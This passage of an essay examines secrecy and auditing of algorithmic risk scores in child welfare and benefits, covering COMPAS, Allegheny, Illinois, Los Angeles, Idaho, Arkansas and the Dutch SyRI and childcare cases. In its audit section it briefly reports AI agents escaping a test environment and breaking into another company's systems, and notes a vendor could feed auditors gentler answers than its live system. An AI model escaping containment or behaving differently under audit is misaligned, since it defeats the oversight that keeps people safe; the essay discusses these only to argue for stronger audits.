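Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for algorithms in some kinds of situation. One reason in child protection is scale. A badly chosen variable affects every family in the county, and the next county too if it buys the same product, whereas a screener's prejudice affects only the calls she takes. Another reason is that people can question a screener. For example, her supervisor can ask whether she would have decided differently if the father had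 not been in jail. Her answer may be unreliable, but a parent's lawyer can test it against her other decisions.

The comparison also confuses secrecy with complexity. Nobody can read a screener's brain, but the vendor can read its own regression and chooses not to let others do so. A county would not keep a screener who knew exactly why she had sent an investigator but refused to say because a competitor might copy her method. The double-standard argument works better as a defence of models too complex for anyone to follow, though even then a county can choose between kinds of model, which it cannot do with brains. *The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable, and Kroll and his earlier co-authors had already noted that deploying a system nobody can interpret is itself a design decision.

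If anything, the argument is a good reason to test human screeners too. An auditor who measures a model's missed cases and errors by group could do the same for decisions that screeners made without the model.

### A secret score in court

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) comes close to applying the view that a vendor may keep a model secret if outsiders test it. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation. Northpointe, the vendor, treated the tool's weights as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that this kept him from checking the accuracy of the information used to sentence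 him.

The court ruled against Loomis. His report listed 21 questions and answers, such as how often police had arrested him, and he could have corrected any that were wrong. The judge had seen no more of the model than Loomis had, and said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. But the court restricted the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report must also warn them that the vendor has kept the weights secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, that some studies have raised concerns about minority offenders, and that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. In its announcement, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, the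 vendor equivant presented the decision as approval for the state to continue using COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The court's reasoning protects people from wrong inputs much better than from a wrong formula. Loomis could dispute the number of his arrests but not how heavily they counted. He said that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared men with other men. Anyone allowed to enter the same answers for a man and a woman could have seen how gender affected the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused a brief from Northpointe over her dissent.

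Warnings are a weak substitute for that knowledge. A judge who learns that nobody has validated the tool locally has a reason to doubt the score, but no way to tell how much to discount it. Warnings would probably help even less in child protection. Loomis had a lawyer, an expert witness and a judge who gave reasons in open court, whereas a screener decides quickly and the family may not know that a score exists. Allegheny's default for high scores is also the opposite of the Wisconsin court's rule, because the score can decide the matter when no supervisor objects.

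### How a confidential audit works

Outsiders have learned a good deal about COMPAS without seeing its weights, by comparing scores with later arrests. The Wisconsin opinion cites a New York study that found satisfactory accuracy. It also cites an analysis of about 10,000 Florida defendants by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputed that analysis. A confidential audit would let a few people learn more while the vendor kept the model secret from everyone else.

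The agency or a court should choose the auditor, because a vendor has an obvious interest in choosing a gentle one. The auditor signs an agreement to use the material only for the audit and, ideally, not to work for a competitor for some time. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to prevent leaks. The auditor can work in a secure room, for example, or run tests through an interface that does not let her copy the weights. They distinguish black-box access, which lets an auditor submit cases and see the results, from white-box access to the model's internals and "outside-the-box" access to the records of its development. Applied to a child protection model, the differences look roughly like this:

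| What the auditor has | What she can find | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Past scores and later outcomes | Precision, missed cases and errors by group | Which variable causes an error |
| The ability to submit altered cases | Whether changing one fact, such as a postcode, moves the score | Failures in rare combinations she never tries, or answers the vendor has altered |
| The code and weights | The effect of every variable, and coding mistakes | Poor choices of training records |
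| Training data, documents and internal tests | Mistakes such as splitting siblings between training and test records | How screeners use the score |

An auditor can miss some faults at every level. If she checks the scores only against court-ordered removals, she won't know whether the scores predict harm. She also has limited evidence about families nobody investigated, because the agency may have no record of harm in those homes.

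How much an auditor needs a model's weights depends on what the auditor is looking for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models on invented data and measured how accurately an automated auditor could estimate the gap between each model's average predictions for two groups. More queries and a larger auditing model helped more than access to the internals did. In another experiment, the developer sometimes substituted the model's answer to a different input, and access to the internals was decisive in catching these substitutions. The models in the first experiment had only five inputs each, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for a county's model. Still, the result is encouraging for agencies because they already hold the case records that a fairness audit needs most.

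Black-box tests show how a system behaves in practice only if the auditor tests the same system that the agency uses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends black-box access as a minimum, partly on the grounds that the results are sure to reflect this behavior. But a vendor could send an auditor more careful answers than it sends a hotline, much as Volkswagen designed its engine software to cheat on emissions tests. An agency can make this much harder by saving every score its screeners see, along with the data behind it, so that the auditor can resubmit a random sample and look for differences.

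Restrictive terms can undermine an audit even if the vendor answers honestly. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. A county that accepted similar terms would learn mostly what the vendor was willing to reveal.

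An audit agreement therefore has to settle in advance what the auditor may publish. A vendor can reasonably ask to check a draft for code and weights, but it has a much weaker claim to withhold error rates, which reveal no trade secrets. Casper and colleagues add that readers need to know what access and methods the auditor had, because "no bias found" means much less after a few hundred queries than after a full inspection. The published findings should also name the model version and its thresholds, since agencies retrain their models and change their thresholds, as Allegheny has done, and a new version may make different errors.

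## The view that disclosure does not justify scoring families

Some critics would want a county to stop scoring families even if it published its whole model and let auditors test every part of it. They include civil liberties lawyers, researchers and parents whom agencies have investigated. Many of them call child protection "family policing", a term that also appears in Georgetown Law's *Data and Automation in Child Welfare*, a statement against the current use of these tools. They object to secrecy, but also to the records behind the score and to what agencies do with it.

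### Predicting what an agency will do

*Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, a 2021 ACLU report by Samant, Horowitz and colleagues, compares predicting maltreatment from removals with predicting crime from arrests. Police can arrest someone who has done nothing illegal, and an agency can remove a child who has not been maltreated. Arrests and removals both depend partly on the officials whose judgement the tool is supposed to improve.

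Richard Wexler, who runs the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (not the Wexler who wrote on trade secrets), calls such scores self-fulfilling prophecies. In remarks quoted in Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), he describes an agency that mistakes a family's poverty for neglect. A year later the family is still poor, the agency makes the same mistake, and the model's supporters count this as a correct prediction. Testing the model on held-back records would not expose the error, because those records contain the same confusion. A county could therefore publish a high precision figure that partly reflects caseworkers repeating the same mistake.

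This confusion could arise in many cases. Neglect was the only form of maltreatment in 61% of the cases that American agencies substantiated, according to Samant and colleagues, and New York City's child protection agency counts a lack of adequate food, clothing or shelter as neglect.

The best evidence against the argument comes from hospitals. Allegheny's developers found more hospital encounters for injury after high-risk reports, and Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* quotes the commentator Dee Wilson on the size of the difference. The highest-scoring 5% of children had almost three times the injury rate of the lowest-scoring half, and ten times the rate of abusive injury, self-harm and suicide. Opening a case file does not injure a child, so the scores must track something besides the agency's habits. However, comparing the top 5% with the bottom half makes the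 model look better than it is, and the result covers only one county, so developers elsewhere would have to repeat the check before relying on it.

### The audit of a national model

In 2019 and 2020 Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, examined a model that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children. The international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes the findings without naming the country or the funder.

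The model combined 280 variables from seven administrative sources, including the census, school records, criminal records and the child protection agency's own files. Every month, childhood offices in the pilot municipalities received its recommendations on which children to look at first, with a suggested alert for those whose estimated risk reached the 95th percentile. The score estimated the chance that a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family, but officials presented it as the child's risk of vulnerability. The developers had considered five outcomes and chosen the one that the model could predict best, although others came closer to a violation of the child's rights. Many children suffer severe violations without entering such a programme, because it lacks places, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them.

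The main measure of the model's performance was an AUC of 0.94. Authorities separated about 3 in every 1,000 children, and the model's alerts identified 73% of those children. The auditors worried that a caseworker who heard that the model was "94 percent accurate" would wrongly rule out risk to a child without an alert, so they recommended telling staff the 73% figure instead.

The two figures are compatible, though, and 73% is a better result than the auditors make it sound. If alerts went to 5% of children, a child with an alert was about fifteen times as likely as the average child to enter a separation programme. The model was therefore good at finding likely separations, even though the same figures imply that only about 4 in 100 children with alerts would enter a programme. Neither figure measures how well the model found children in danger.

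Predicted risk rose steeply with age. The auditors' disparity ratio, which compares how often different groups received a high-risk prediction, was 0.77 for children aged 3 or under and 1.8 for those aged 14 to 17. These ratios would differ even in a perfect model if the authorities separated teenagers more often, so they cannot show whether the model was wrong more often about teenagers or about babies. The developers had left 16- and 17-year-olds out of both the training and the test data, so nobody had measured the model's errors for them, yet the system scored them every month. It also scored children with no parental information on file, whom the developers had left out too.

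### Families with longer files

Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) includes Allegheny's tool among three case studies of computerised social services. According to Youth Today, Eubanks counted a quarter of the tool's variables as direct measures of poverty and another quarter as measures of contact with child welfare and juvenile justice. The county automatically collected the data on food assistance, cash welfare and Medicaid. A family that pays for its own therapist or borrows from relatives creates no such records. Eubanks therefore argued that the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting", as quoted in Eticas Foundation's *Biased algorithms are determining whether parents get to keep their kids*.

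Her count applies to the first version of the tool. The county did not list benefits records among the sources for its 2019 rebuild, which still used jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health records. Publishing the variables lets outsiders see how heavily a model relies on public service records, but it cannot correct the imbalance, because the county has no comparable records of wealthier families.

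The Latin American audit found a similar pattern. Scores rose as parents' education and municipal income fell, and a child was almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction if a relative had passed through the child protection agency. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the model worked as a poverty detector. Eticas had publicly predicted this when the government announced the system, so it came to the audit with a view. Hardship can put children in real danger, so a link with poverty does not prove that the model is in error. An official does make an error by treating the hardship as the parents' fault.

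Missing records cause a different problem. Many migrant children in that country lack a national identification number, so they were probably under-represented in the data. Citizen children received high-risk predictions at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children, although the auditors thought foreign children were more likely to be in danger. Poor families can be scored as too dangerous or too safe, depending on which records the state keeps about them. Removing sensitive variables doesn't solve this. The developers had excluded indigenous status, but indigenous children still received higher predictions than others, with ratios of 1.0 and 0.78, and the exclusion mainly made the difference harder to monitor.

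Records can also be wrong because of how officials obtained them. Data collected from New York parents under coercive conditions may misrepresent their families, according to an article published by the Social Science Research Council. Kiara Harris, a mother who accepted services because she feared losing her daughter, told Defector that she took care to show no weakness when caseworkers visited. Any record of those visits is probably not a frank account of what she needed.

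Caseworkers share some of these doubts. Those Wildeman studied complained that scores gave too much weight to the past and ignored a family's present circumstances, but they showed no objection in principle to using the scores.

### Openness without the power to refuse

Kate Crawford, whose institute had called for an end to black boxes in government, was also sceptical of transparency. In *Seeing without knowing*, she and Mike Ananny argued that people too easily equate seeing inside a system with being able to govern it. Information changes an official's behaviour only if someone can use it to penalise him or her, and publication leaves individuals to find and interpret that information. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) similarly concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. A parent gains very little from reading that her history of hotline calls raised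 her score if she can neither refuse the scoring nor make the agency reconsider.

Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, asked people with experience of the child welfare system whether agencies should use risk models at all. They held seven workshops over Zoom with 35 people, including 14 parents affected by the system and 20 people who had worked for a child welfare agency or studied child social work, with some people in both groups. After a ten-minute explanation of how the models work, each workshop group discussed them for an hour and then proposed changes. Of the 32 people who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral.

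Parents expected more surveillance, and one said she would now have to fight a computer system as well as the agency. Workers worried that managers would blame them if they disagreed with a score and a child later died. A few participants thought models could improve daily decisions while larger reforms were under way. Many wanted the money to go directly to families.

Participants wanted strict rules on how agencies may use data and models, and they wanted affected families to have a say in whether and how agencies build the models. They also wanted regular evaluations, especially of racial bias. They did not ask for "greater transparency", but the public could not judge these evaluations unless agencies disclosed a good deal about how the models perform.

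The workshops cannot show how common these opinions are. The researchers recruited 13 people through an organisation for affected parents and found the others mainly by referral. They also reached few people who had grown up in foster care, some of whom might worry more about the cases an agency misses.

In *Calculated Risks*, Washington (2026) interviewed 12 Black parents affected by New York's model. They said they felt judged by it through the services required of them and the way caseworkers treated them, although they could not see the decisions behind either. It is hard to tell from such accounts which effects came from the score and which from the investigation around it. Several parents also said that a flag had moved them up the queue for public housing. Washington wants agencies to disclose how they use families' data, as do Samant and colleagues. Samant and colleagues want this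 disclosure before an agency adopts a tool, and also call for a way to contest the tool's use in a particular case.

Critics who doubt the value of transparency still need information to oppose a model, starting with the fact that it exists. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised and blocked a model meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system. Oregon's Department of Human Services said it would stop using its child welfare algorithm at the end of June 2022, according to Public News Service (2022), after criticism from Senator Ron Wyden and others. In the Latin American case, Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Eticas does not know whether the government adopted any of its recommendations and assumes that the scoring continues.

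### Whether openness protects the practice

Some critics suspect that openness helps keep scoring in place. Once an agency publishes its variables and invites comments, people argue about which variables to drop and where to set the threshold rather than whether to score families at all. The agency can then cite the consultation as a sign of public consent.

Stapleton and colleagues cite earlier workshops that other researchers ran with a child welfare agency. Participants in those workshops were also uncomfortable with algorithms, and the researchers proposed "greater transparency and improved communication strategies" as a remedy. The researchers thus treated an objection to scoring as a failure to explain it. One participant in Stapleton's study suspected that the study was meant to help developers prepare answers to their opponents.

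A New York agency uses a model to rank families for housing vouchers. According to Defector, it has only 100 vouchers to distribute. Publishing the formula would let people argue about whether the right 100 families received them, but the more important decision was to fund so few.

Still, the evidence that publication prolongs the use of a model is thin, and some of it suggests the opposite. The ACLU could audit Allegheny's tool in detail partly because the county had disclosed so much, whereas opponents could not use the Latin American report because it was unpublished. Openness probably legitimises scoring most when an agency consults people only about details. This criticism would apply much less to an agency that published its case for scoring before it bought or built a model and was willing to drop the plan.

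### The comparison with an unaided screener

Defenders of risk models reply that somebody has to decide which reports to investigate, and that people deciding without a model have the same faults. Erin Dalton, who pioneered Allegheny's tool, said workers should not have to make as many as 16,000 of these decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information" (quoted by NCJA). In an opinion article, Flatley and Barkley (2025) say that algorithmic decisions, unlike human ones, "can be examined, tested, and corrected".

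For hotline calls, this is a good answer to the complaints about removals and unequal records. A screener can also confuse poverty with neglect, and she looks up many of the same case histories. If the county withdraws its model, it keeps the habits that produced the training data. Those habits are also harder to test than a model. An auditor can give a model the same case twice with one fact changed, but a screener may remember the first version. Evidence that a model is biased is therefore not enough to show that families would be better off without it.

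The reply is less convincing when critics propose an alternative other than an unaided screener. Many of Stapleton's participants wanted smaller caseloads, better training and direct financial help, and some wanted to use administrative data to evaluate agencies and their workers, which does not require scoring any family. Linda Spears, who heads the Child Welfare League of America and considers the models potentially useful, said that they "will not fix all of the things that contribute to poor decisionmaking", according to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026). ACF (2026) is nevertheless offering $6 million in federal money for pilots of the models.

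The comparison with human screeners also fails when an agency scores families whom nobody has reported. Allegheny's Hello Baby programme, which began in 2020, sorts newborns into three tiers by their estimated chance of removal before the age of three. Staff visit parents in the highest tier to offer help, but the law requires them to report any maltreatment they see, so accepting help can make a report more likely. No screener would otherwise have judged every newborn in the county, or gone through 3.9 million children's files each month. An agency that wants to do this has to show that the help is worth the added scrutiny, regardless of the faults of human screeners.

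## What happened where the scoring rules were secret

If secret scoring rules do serious harm, it should be visible where agencies used them. In Illinois and Los Angeles, a vendor owned the rules. Idaho's health department wrote its own formula and still called it a trade secret, while the Dutch government withheld the rules of its own fraud-detection systems. In Arkansas, researchers had published the method, but disabled people could not find out how it had set their hours of care. Secrecy usually came with bad data, careless coding or a decision to spend less, so it takes some work to tell how much of the damage secrecy caused.

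### Illinois and the meaning of a score

The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services bought a tool called Rapid Safety Feedback from Eckerd Connects, a Florida child welfare nonprofit, and its for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology. The two organisations mined the department's electronic files and gave children named in hotline allegations a score from 1 to 100. The department told the public that the score was a child's risk of being killed or severely injured within two years, according to Chicago Tribune reporting excerpted in Miller (2017), *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program*.

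The Tribune used the state's public records law to obtain the scores. The tool gave more than 4,100 children a 90% or higher probability of death or serious injury within two years, including 369 children, all under nine, whose probability was 100%. If these probabilities were accurate, at least 3,690 of the children would be expected to die or suffer serious injury in that time. The alerts alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers. The tool had not given a high score to Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old who died in April 2017 after at least ten investigations by the department. That December, the department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting much", as the Associated Press (2017) reported.

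Eckerd Connects stood by its model. Its spokesperson said that the department had acknowledged multiple errors in the data it supplied, and that accurate data would have led to different results. He added that the 4,100 cases were less than 3% of the 150,000 or more that Eckerd had analysed over two years. He said the scores showed how closely a case matched those of children who had died or suffered severe maltreatment, and did not predict that the child would come to harm. He conceded that the wording on the department's portal was confusing and said that Eckerd had corrected it. Eckerd recommended that only experienced staff trained on the model use the scores, but in Illinois the alerts went to front-line caseworkers without that training, according to Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children*.

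The 3% figure is a weak defense of the tool, because Eckerd did not give the tool's precision in its statement. Walker's evidence against the tool was also weak, since any tool that flags so few children will miss some deaths.

Eckerd's claims about the data had more support. The Associated Press reported that the program failed to link investigations of many children to those of their siblings or of other adults in the same home. According to Route Fifty, regulations had also forced the department to erase reports it judged unfounded. A family investigated ten times may therefore have had a much shorter history in the data.

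The most damaging part of Eckerd's reply is its explanation of what the score meant. Because such deaths are rare, a child can closely resemble past victims and still be very unlikely to die. A caseworker who sees "90%" on a screen will understandably take it for a probability. Eckerd could have prevented this mistake by publishing one accurate sentence about what the number measured, without revealing any weights.

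In December 2016, a year before the programme ended, Morisy asked the department for the algorithm, the training materials and any studies of the tool's accuracy (*Illinois Department of Children and Family Services Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback*, 2016). The department sent a letter and two redacted contracts. The Chronicle of Social Change noted that the department had bought the tool without competitive bids. According to a Tribune passage that a reader posted below Miller's article, state inspectors found mismanagement and said that the department had avoided the state's rules on open bidding by classing the deal as a grant.

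Bad data and a misleading label probably caused most of the damage in Illinois, but secrecy made it harder to learn from the failure. Walker blamed the model and Eckerd blamed the data, and outsiders could not tell who was right. An auditor with access to the model could have corrected the records for a sample of children, scored them again and checked whether the results improved. The answer also mattered outside Illinois, because Eckerd said that agencies in seven other states were using variants of the program.

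Ohio was one of the seven. *Predictive analytics at family agencies (featuring Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback)* reports that Lipton asked the state's Department of Job and Family Services for contracts, training materials, accuracy studies and code. A spokesman replied that the request was moot because the department had dropped the tool after a pilot. When Lipton asked for the pilot's records instead, the spokesman said they concerned proprietary information "that's not ours to share" and told her to contact Eckerd. A vendor can plausibly call its code a trade secret, but it is hard to see why an agency's own assessment of a failed pilot should belong to the vendor.

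Other states had reason to want such an assessment. In 2019, after Illinois had given up on the tool, New Hampshire officials sought $216,000 to keep using it for two more years (State of New Hampshire, 2019). They wanted to buy it without competitive bidding because Eckerd had developed it, and they described it as dependent on Mindshare's "proprietary web-based software".

### Los Angeles and a vendor's test results

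Los Angeles County tested a vendor's model and abandoned it. In the pilot, Project AURA, the software company SAS scored children from 0 to 1,000, with 800 or above indicating the highest risk. LAist reported a claim that the algorithm accurately identified the most serious cases 76% of the time. But Michael Nash, a retired judge who ran the county's Office of Child Protection, told the county's supervisors in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics in Assessing Safety* (2017) that the pilot had correctly flagged 171 children and wrongly flagged 3,829.

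These figures are compatible if 76% was the share of serious cases that the model caught. There would then have been 225 serious cases, of which the model found 171, or exactly 76%. This reading is an inference. An official who heard "76%" might have expected about three in four flags to be right, but only about one in 23 was. Nash worried that so many false alarms would overwhelm the county's staff.

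He also objected that AURA was a "black box" that did not show how variables influenced the scores. But the county had found the model's main practical fault by comparing scores with outcomes, without seeing inside the model. This supports the view that outsiders can test a secret model well enough to reject it. Fixing the model would have been harder, because the county could not see which variables produced the false alarms. The county's child welfare department next joined a state project to develop a transparent model, which Nash called a "glass box".

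Nash recommended that the county keep the Structured Decision Making checklist, even though its weights were also proprietary. A statewide study had found that 13.4% of families the checklist rated very high risk had a child removed after a later investigation within 18 months, compared with 1.5% of families rated low risk.

Many caseworkers distrusted the checklist. Nash thought the hidden weights reinforced their belief that it was biased against poor families, and some workers told his office they filled it in only after making a decision. The supervisors had asked for his report after the death of 11-year-old Yonatan A., whose family the checklist had rated high risk in four investigations. Nobody can know whether published weights would have made workers take those ratings more seriously. Workers also complained about poor training, which publishing the weights would not have fixed.

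### Idaho's formula

In 2011, many of the roughly 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities in an Idaho Medicaid programme learned that the state was cutting their annual budgets for help at home and in the community. One of them, known in court as K.W., was 30, had severe epilepsy and needed trained staff to watch him around the clock. The state had cut his budget by more than $20,000 the previous year. A hearing officer reversed that cut, and the state then reduced the budget by 29%. According to the complaint quoted in Courthouse News' *What's the Big Secret?*, others lost as much as 42%.

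The formula was simple. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how an assessor interviewed each person, completed a six-page inventory of needs and entered the answers in a form. The software started with a fixed dollar amount and added or subtracted a set amount for each answer. One plaintiff, K.C., started at $24,476.75, lost $3,190.68 because of her age and gained $8,881.87 because of her living situation. The department had built the tool from past records using statistical software, and then applied the same amounts year after year. Almost anyone could have followed the calculation if the department had shown them the amounts.

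When Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, asked how the department had calculated the budgets, officials told him that it was a trade secret, he recounts in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017). Even people who appealed could see only the assessor's entries and the final amount. The plaintiffs sued in January 2012, and within a couple of weeks the judge ordered the department to disclose the formula.

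The plaintiffs' experts then examined the records behind it. The department had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and thrown out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems. Some of the rest were incomplete or unbelievable, including one person's budget of $24 million. The department loaded 998 records into its software, which could use only 733, about a fifth of the original 3,512. The department's own analyst found that one region was substantially under-represented.

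The department argued that 733 records were enough to be statistically significant. Judge B. Lynn Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested many unknown ones, as well as poor quality control. Officials estimated that the formula gave too little to 10% to 15% of participants, or hundreds of people. They knew they should recalibrate it every year but had not, and they had never checked how many budgets were too low. Before the department ended manual reviews, staff raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. The people who got a review presumably included many with strong complaints, so 62% is not the error rate for all participants.

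The department had gone to court to keep secret how the assessment became a dollar figure, but none of the officials Eppink questioned under oath could explain it. Each of them referred him to somebody else, until "everybody was pointing around in a circle".

He put the cost of testing the formula at about $50,000, which is close to the figure in Citron's hypothetical case and less than $15 for each of the roughly 4,000 people the lawsuit eventually covered. The court's order against the cuts restored about $30 million a year in assistance, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

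In 2015 the federal appeals court upheld the extension of that order to all participants (Willamette Law Online, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2015). In March 2016 Judge Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. He told the department to plan improvements and regular tests. He also faulted the appeals process because it depended on a "health and safety" standard that the department had never defined. But he dismissed the plaintiffs' claim that the budget limits discriminated against them on their face, and he would not rule in advance that any cut would put them at serious risk of ending up in an institution. In a partial settlement, the state agreed to let participants and the public inspect and copy its formulas.

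### The assessment manuals Idaho could not release

Part of the process remained secret after the state disclosed its formula. Each budget depended partly on an assessment called the Scales of Independent Behavior–Revised, copyrighted by the publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt. Assessors rated how well a person could do tasks such as copying a circle or asking for food, then transferred the scores by hand from many pages to separate worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The department let people look at specific questions and answers but not copy them, and it would not allow the booklet as evidence at appeal hearings.

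The publisher said that copying would reduce its sales and that people might prepare their answers. Judge Winmill found that the risk of wrongly cutting someone's budget outweighed this harm. He wrote that a protective order could cover the booklet and that participants usually needed only the scoring pages and worksheets. Although the secret formula belonged to the state and the secret booklet to a company, both kinds of secrecy made it harder for a person to show that a score was wrong.

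The department agreed to develop a new budget system and chose another assessment for it, the Supports Intensity Scale. Again the owner, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, would not allow the release of the user's manual. In August 2023 the court ruled that using the scale while hiding its manual "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", as quoted in ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The association then stopped working with Idaho.

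The department had warned that this would happen, and it had been willing to share the manual with the plaintiffs. This is fair evidence that a disclosure rule can deprive an agency of a tool it wants, in this case one used in 20 states. But the department was also partly responsible for the delay. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) faults it for postponing the new system on its own initiative, without seeking money to run the old and new assessments side by side or asking the court for more time, and the judge held the department in civil contempt.

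The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) says officials wrote in January 2026 that the department had had to go "back to square one". The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* explains that participants keep the highest budget they have had since July 2011 while the work continues. The injunction has therefore protected them for years, although the state has not yet produced a better formula.

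Secrecy did more harm in Idaho than in Illinois. There, it prevented people from contesting cuts to their care and hid faults that experts found once they could examine the formula. But it did not cause the errors in the records, and disclosure did not give the state a working formula.

### Arkansas and unexplained cuts

In 2016, Arkansas changed how it set home care hours in a Medicaid programme for older and disabled adults. Until then, nurses had assessed each person and used their judgement to decide how much help that person needed. After the change, nurses still asked the questions, but software used the answers to put each person in one of about two dozen groups, each with its own allotment of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32.

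The method came from interRAI, an international network of researchers, and a private company wrote the software that applied it. The method used fixed rules and did not learn from new cases. Unlike Idaho, Arkansas was not hiding its formula, since specialists could read about the method in academic papers. But the people who lost hours of care received no useful explanation, and the nurses who visited them could not give one.

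Legal Aid of Arkansas represented some of the people whose home care hours the software set, and it found errors in the software during the litigation. The software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours. The company had also installed a version that did not properly account for diabetes. Experts had to compare the software with the method it was supposed to follow, because a person could not have found either error by looking at her own result.

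The rulings dealt mostly with what the state had failed to tell people. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a federal judge found the notices of reduced hours inadequate. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order blocking the new system. A trial judge struck the system down in 2018 because the department had not properly notified the public before adopting it. Citron had made a similar argument about the rules in benefits software.

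Because no one explained the scoring, the coding errors lasted until lawyers became involved. But most people lost care because of the state's decision about how many hours each group would get, and many would have lost hours even if the company had made no mistakes.

### Secret state systems in the Netherlands

The Dutch government ran a fraud-detection system called SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*. A 2014 law allowed public bodies to combine records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts, and search them for signs of fraud. If the system marked someone as a risk, officials could investigate. Municipalities used SyRI in poor neighbourhoods. The government did not publish the risk model or its indicators, arguing that cheats could change their behaviour to avoid detection, and it did not routinely tell people that it had processed their data.

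Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the Dutch state over SyRI, its system for detecting fraud. In February 2020 The Hague District Court struck down the SyRI legislation because it violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state had a legitimate interest in fighting fraud and could use new technology to do so. But the state had disclosed so little that the judges could not verify its claim that SyRI did not use a self-learning model, or check whether the system discriminated against people in the neighbourhoods it targeted. The government did not appeal.

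SyRI is the clearest case of secrecy being a fault in itself. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the system had wrongly accused anyone, which would have been very difficult when people did not know that officials had flagged them. The argument that people will game published rules is strongest in fraud detection, and the judgment does not require a government to publish every threshold. One of the court's objections was that no independent body examined each project before it began. A confidential review might have met that objection, though it would not have notified the people affected.

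The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did far more damage. From 2013 the tax administration used a self-learning risk model to help choose which benefit applications its staff would check. The model learned from past applications that officials had classified as correct or incorrect. For some years, one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax administration €2.75 million. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials had to look for problems in high-scoring applications without any explanation of the scores.

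The tax administration ruined families through what it did after a high score, not through the score itself. If parents had made a small mistake or could not prove that they had paid their share of the childcare costs, it often demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. It also denied many of them a payment plan by labelling their conduct deliberate or grossly negligent. Some of the worst cases began when officials suspected a particular childcare agency and stopped payments to all its customers, which did not require a risk model. A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

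Nearly 70,000 parents applied for redress. By early 2025 the government had recognised about 40,000 of them as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, and was still processing claims for further losses. These totals include many people the model did not help select, so they measure the harm of the whole affair. Secrecy helped discrimination continue, because applicants could not know that their nationality affected their chance of being checked. Even with a public and fair model, officials applying the same repayment rules would still have ruined families, though perhaps different ones.

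### How the cases compare

Idaho and the Netherlands kept their scoring rules secret even though the tools were publicly owned, and New York City did not disclose its in-house tool. The secret rules also had little in common technically, ranging from a simple sum to a self-learning model.

| System | Who owned the rules | Kind of rule | Main causes of harm or failure | What secrecy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
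| **Illinois:** Rapid Safety Feedback | Vendor (proprietary) | Predictive model built from past cases | Bad data and a score presented as a probability | Nobody outside could tell whether the model or the data had failed |
| **Los Angeles:** Project AURA | Vendor (proprietary) | Predictive model | About 22 wrong flags for every right one | The county could reject the model but not see what to fix |
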